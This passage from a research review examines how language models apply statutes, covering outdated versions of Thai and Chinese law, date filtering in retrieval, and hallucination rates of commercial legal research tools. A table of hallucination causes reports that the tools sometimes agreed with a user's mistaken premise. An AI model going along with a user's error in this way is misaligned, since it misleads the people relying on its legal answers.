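|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.34 | 5.18 | 5.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.68 | 4.60 | 5.11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2.08 | 3.79 | 4.27 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.73 | 2.62 | 2.79 |
| Average of all 13 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.52 |

On average, supplying the current text added 1.2 points, and replacing it with the text in force at the time added another 0.3. Supplying any version of the law mattered more than supplying the right one, partly because the cited sections had not changed in 487 of the cases. Scores with the current text were 0.25 points lower than with the text in force where a cited section had been amended, and 0.79 points lower where it had been repealed, which often left no current text to supply.

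The loss on amended sections came entirely from amendments that changed the rule. In 428 cases, the amendment changed the rule the question depended on, and supplying the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, only the wording had changed, and there was no loss. One such amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a provision on dividing property after divorce but kept the equal shares.

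A small edit can change a rule too. The Thai Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", which removed the protection from buyers affected by section 114. Among smaller edits, those that changed the rule still lowered scores by 0.21 points. Near-duplicate removal is most likely to delete one of the versions after a small edit like this.

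Checking citations would not reveal the problem. When supplying the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models cited the correct section number but relied on words that did not apply to the case.

The researchers may have underestimated the harm because of the date they used. They supplied the text in force on the day of the decision, but courts often apply the law as it stood when the events happened. Some of the text labelled as in force may therefore not be the version the court applied.

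### What training still contributes

Supplying the law narrows the gap between stronger and weaker models on Thai cases but doesn't close it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models on 500 of the cases. Supplying the court's sections raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, from 3.79 to 6.38 and Claude Fable 5.1 from 7.40 to 8.04. That cut the gap from 3.6 points to 1.7, but Fable 5.1 still did better from memory than any open-weight model did with the law supplied. It may reason better, know more of the surrounding law, or have read some of these public decisions during training. The results don't separate these explanations.

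Further training on Thai or legal text added little knowledge of statutes. The researchers compared nine models trained this way with their base models or closest relatives. When answering from memory, three scored about half a point higher, while the other six ranged from 0.22 points lower to 0.01 higher. This seems to conflict with the benchmark gains from continued pretraining on Chinese legal text. But the Thai study did not control how much text each developer used or how good it was, so it can't rule out that better text would help.

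Training also affects whether a model looks up the law. With a tool that searched the law in force, 27 of the 33 models improved and six got worse. Four of those six never used the tool. One of the four was OpenThai 2.0 Legal, whose base model made 2.9 searches per case. Legal training had apparently stopped it from searching, and it scored 0.58 points below the base model when both had the tool. Legal training made GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal search more often and apply the law better, although it recalled no more law from memory.

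A model can also tell two versions of the law apart and still apply the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on judgments that Chinese courts issued after the Civil Code took effect in 2021. The models could tell whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. But when identifying the law that governed a dispute, they scored over 0.70 out of 1 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. In most errors, they applied the Code to a case that the older law governed. A mild hint about the rules on timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from under 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored about 0.1.

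For this reason, it seems safer to have the search system filter by date than to ask the model to choose, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues also recommend. The filter still has to use the right date. If a court rules in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016, filtering by the year of the lawsuit would supply the wrong law.

### Errors in commercial research tools

Legal research tools still make errors when they search databases maintained by professional publishers. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three such tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 answering from memory. Practical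 Law gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions because it searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers.

The researchers also judged what contributed to each hallucination. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
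| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misapplied the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI stated that camping on state land in Missouri was a crime and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion describes that law, but the court struck it down in that case. Practical Law applied the "undue burden" test to abortion laws and cited three articles, all of which explain that the Supreme Court had abandoned the test. Better copies of these documents would not have prevented either error.

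The questions were deliberately hard, and the products have had more than two years to improve, but *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still cite the 2024 rates. *Commit or Abstain?* also describes an October 2026 federal case in which a person who wrote court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

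### When the collection is itself scraped

Most of these experiments involved searching official text or collections with reliable dates. A developer who built a search collection from a web crawl would reintroduce three of the four defects: markup artifacts, fragments and old versions.

Repetition mostly stops mattering when the official text is supplied, because a model needs many copies of a provision to memorize it but only one to read it. A county ordinance with a single good copy online is then as usable as section 1332(a). Extra copies can still crowd other documents out of the search results, but a developer can limit the results to one copy per section. Magesh and colleagues warn that repetition in the training text can still do harm if a model follows a common rule from its training instead of the less common one in the prompt.

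Markup artifacts reappear because the model reads whatever the extractor produced. Bangladeshi statutes can become ambiguous in plain text, like the flattened overtime exemption. Many sections include illustrations labelled (a) and (b), as the clauses of the rule are, so an example can look like part of the law. Strong models may often work out the intended structure, but none of these experiments supplied damaged text, so they don't show how often.

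Text supplied to a model can also be fragmentary. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, report that web search results often cut provisions short and mix them with commentary. The German systems reduced this problem by searching short passages but giving the model the whole provision. This doesn't help when an exception is in a different section, as with the firearms exemption for government use.

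Old versions of a law could do more harm in a search collection than in training text. During training, thousands of current copies can outweigh an old one, but in retrieval a single old page at the top of the results can determine the answer. A date filter can't remove that page unless the collection records when each version was in force, which a web crawl does not. Keeping only the newest version isn't enough, because 50.7% of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed. Some official publishers supply these dates, but for German law Prior and colleagues had to rely on buzer.de, a privately run website.
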